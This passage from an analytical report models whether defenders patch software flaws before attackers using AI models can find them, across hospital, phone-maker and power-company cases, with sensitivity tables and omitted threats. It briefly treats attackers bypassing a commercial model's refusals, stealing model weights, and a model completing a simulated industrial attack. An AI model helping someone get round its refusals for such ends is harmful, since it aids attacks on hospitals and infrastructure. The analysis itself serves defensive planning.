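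This suits ransomware groups, which can attack anyone, much better than a state that wants one particular power company. It also means the 87% is a better measure of the danger to hospitals as a group than of the danger to any one hospital.

Each failed attempt also gives the defender a chance to notice the attacker. If each failure has a 10% chance of permanently locking the attacker out, an attacker with a 2% chance of success per attempt has a 17% chance of ever succeeding, down from 87%. A hospital could get most of that benefit from monitoring that catches only one failure in ten, as long as somebody acts on the failures it catches.

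An attacker may also learn from each failure, which raises p over successive attempts. AI agents make this learning easier, since they can record what went wrong and try something else. The formula therefore overstates the attacker's chance of success against a well-monitored defender without exploitable weaknesses, and understates it against a defender that gives a patient attacker unlimited practice.

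### Three cases

The cases use the same figures except where the defenders clearly differ. The figure for finding flaws is 14 days, because AISI took two weeks to find flaws in its own platform. Software makers took an average of 52 days to release a fix after a report from Project Zero.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* gives a median of 87 days to install fixes for flaws that attackers are known to use. Moody's, a credit-rating company, took this figure from February 2026 data covering many kinds of organisation. Adding the 52 days gives a total of 139, within the three to five months that Tuskira estimates between a private report and an installed fix.

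No study measures how many days of delay the restrictions cause. The 14-day delay used in the cases is an assumption, as are the update times of up to 30 days for most phones and two years for industrial controllers.

| Days | Hospital | Phone maker | Power company's office | Power company's controllers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Releasing a fix | 52 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
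| Installing it | 87 | 30 | 87 | 730 |
| Delay from restrictions | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| **Lag needed** | **167** | **110** | **167** | **810** |
| Lag available | 122 to 213 | 122 to 213 | 0 | 0 |
| Result | Uncertain | Holds | Fails | Fails |

#### A ransomware group against a hospital

The group downloads an open-weight model. The hospital does not search for flaws in its own software, so the lag runs from the day its suppliers first used a comparable model. The hospital needs a lag of at least 167 days, or about five and a half months, which is in the middle of the expected range. It would be 45 days short with a lag of four months and have 46 days to spare with a lag of seven.

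If the group instead bypasses the refusals of a commercially available model, it may have no lag, and the hospital falls short by 167 days. A supplier with early access to a restricted model would recover some of that time.

If the hospital fails the test, a typical flaw could still be open when the group has a model able to find it. The group would still have to get in, spread and destroy the backups before the hospital lost patient records for good. Most ransomware attacks begin with a compromised account, so a hospital that passed the test would still face most of its present risk. Offline backups and a second login step on every account would protect it whether it passed or failed.

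#### A spyware vendor against a phone maker

The phone maker needs only 110 days, because most phones install updates automatically. It has 12 to 103 days to spare against a vendor with an open-weight model. If the vendor were approved to use the same restricted model at the same time as the maker, the maker would be 110 days short.

Because the vendor needs several flaws to work together, the maker can break most chains with only moderate success at finding flaws. DarkSword, for example, chained six. If the maker has a 30% chance of finding and fixing each flaw before the vendor can use it, and the chances are independent, a six-flaw chain survives only 12% of the time. At 10% per flaw, it survives 53% of the time.

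These chances are also unlikely to be independent. An expert vendor would choose the kinds of flaws that the maker's tools tend to miss, and it can keep spares to replace any the maker fixes. The maker still gains if replacing flaws takes the vendor longer than it used to, because the maker's aim is to prevent standing access to phones in general.

The case covers only flaws that AI can find from now on, but the vendor may also hold flaws that its staff found years ago. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite research suggesting that defenders rarely rediscover flaws that attackers hold, though they call it inconclusive. The research also predates AI searches of software on this scale. If the maker's model finds many of those old flaws, the vendor loses part of its stock without the maker knowing that it was ever in danger.

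#### A smaller state against a power company

A state steals the weights of a new model on the day the power company first gets it. The company's office computers need a lag of 167 days before the state gets the model, but they have none. A theft 167 days later would put the company at its break point, so the date of the theft matters as much as whether it happens.

Defending the controllers would require the state's AI to lag the defenders' by more than two years, but the state could download a model of similar ability within about seven months. Theft therefore makes little difference, and an assessor who concentrated on the security of AI developers would miss the main weakness. Limiting who can reach the controllers would protect them more than any realistic lead in AI would. The dam near New York, for example, escaped damage from its Iranian intruder because its gate was disconnected.

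In AISI's industrial simulation, Cooling Tower, the newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. At that rate, five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of at least one success. Unlike the simulation, a real plant has engineers who might notice the failures, and its layout would be less familiar to the model. But a state could copy the plant's equipment and practise on the copy first, where nobody at the company could see its failures.

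### Which input moves the break point most

The hospital case is the best one for comparing the inputs because a lag of 167 days puts it exactly at its break point. Each row below changes only one input. Positive numbers show the hospital's spare time, and negative numbers show its shortfall.

| Input changed | Better case | Result | Worse case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay from restrictions (14 days) | 0 | +14 | 30 | −16 |
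| Finding the flaw (14) | 1 | +13 | 30 | −16 |
| Releasing a fix (52) | 7 | +45 | 90 | −38 |
| Installing it (87) | 7 | +80 | 730 | −643 |
| Access lag (167) | 213 | +46 | 0 | −167 |

Installation time affects the result most, in both directions. The seven days in the better case are optimistic but not absurd. SC Media reports that in a Miggo-sponsored survey of 900 organisations by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 83% said they fix serious flaws within a week. Respondents may have been describing their policy rather than what happens on every machine.

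Measured repair times are less flattering, and they conflict. Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026) reports that the security-testing company Synack put the average repair time at 38 days in 2025, down from 63 the year before. Synack has reason to present its customers as fast. The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* reports that in Verizon's 2026 study, the median time to finish installing patches rose from 32 to 43 days. With Verizon's 43 days, the hospital would need a lag of 123 days instead of 167, and would come within a day of passing with a lag of only four months.

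#### How a flood of fixes slows installation

The table treats each input as separate, but more discovery can slow installation. In Cosandal and colleagues' model, fixes wait in a queue, and the average time until one is finished depends on the team's spare capacity. If a team can install 100 fixes a month and 80 arrive, each takes about a day and a half on average. At 95 a month it takes six days, at 99 it takes a month, and at 100 the delay grows without limit.

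A hospital can therefore seem to be coping until a small increase in the number of fixes it has to install overwhelms it. AI could cause such an increase. Help Net Security describes Mythos Preview finding about 25 verified flaws a day while maintainers fixed roughly 1.5 a day. If the maintainers catch up, those fixes will reach the hospital.

FIRST, an international association of security teams, expects organisations to report about 66,000 new flaws in 2026. But it found that the share needing fast action has stayed steady, and it forecasts a steady load to the end of the year for teams patching live systems, Help Net Security reports. A hospital that installs the urgent fixes first can therefore stay below its limit even if the total keeps rising. It has to recognise which fixes are urgent, and few models refuse to help with that.

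Cosandal and colleagues worked out how a defender that both finds and patches vulnerabilities, such as a software maker, should divide a fixed budget. The best division makes the rate of discovery equal to the spare capacity for patching. Spending more on a better model while the repair team has no spare capacity would therefore be a mistake.

#### Where restrictions matter more

Removing all the delay that restrictions cause gains the hospital only 14 days, less than a fifth of what faster installation could gain. Restrictions have a larger effect when they deny a defender the model altogether, because that reduces its access lag. A supplier left out of an early-access programme could lose months.

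They also matter more once an intruder is inside, when the race takes hours. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the AI attacker needed about four hours to overrun the undefended technology company. If a hospital facing the same attack took two hours to notice it, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, and half an hour to approve a response, it would have about an hour and a half left. If it had to wait eight hours for the approver to arrive in the morning, the response would come about six hours too late.

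A restriction that does no harm to patching can therefore decide the outcome of an attack. A defender with limited time to argue for exceptions should first ask for permission to disconnect ordinary computers automatically, and arrange in advance for a model that will examine malicious code. Faster refusals or approvals in the routine search for flaws would help it much less.

### What the test omits

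The test covers flaws that AI can find. Middle-tier adversaries have other ways in, and several of them make access lag irrelevant.

- **Bought exploits.** An adversary that buys a working exploit, as CL0P has done, does not need to find the flaw. For that flaw the lag is zero, whatever model the buyer has.
- **Bribery.** A cartel that pays an administrator for a password avoids every stage in the test. A hospital that patched everything within a day would be just as exposed.
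- **Coercion.** In the timing test, human approval appears only as a delay. The test ignores the risk that somebody threatens the approver, so it makes relying on a single approver look safer than it is.
- **Safety from arrest.** This increases the number of attempts. A criminal who may be caught has to stop at some point, but a North Korean unit can make one attempt a day for years. At 0.2% per attempt, and if the attempts were independent, it would succeed at least once 52% of the time within a year and 89% within three.
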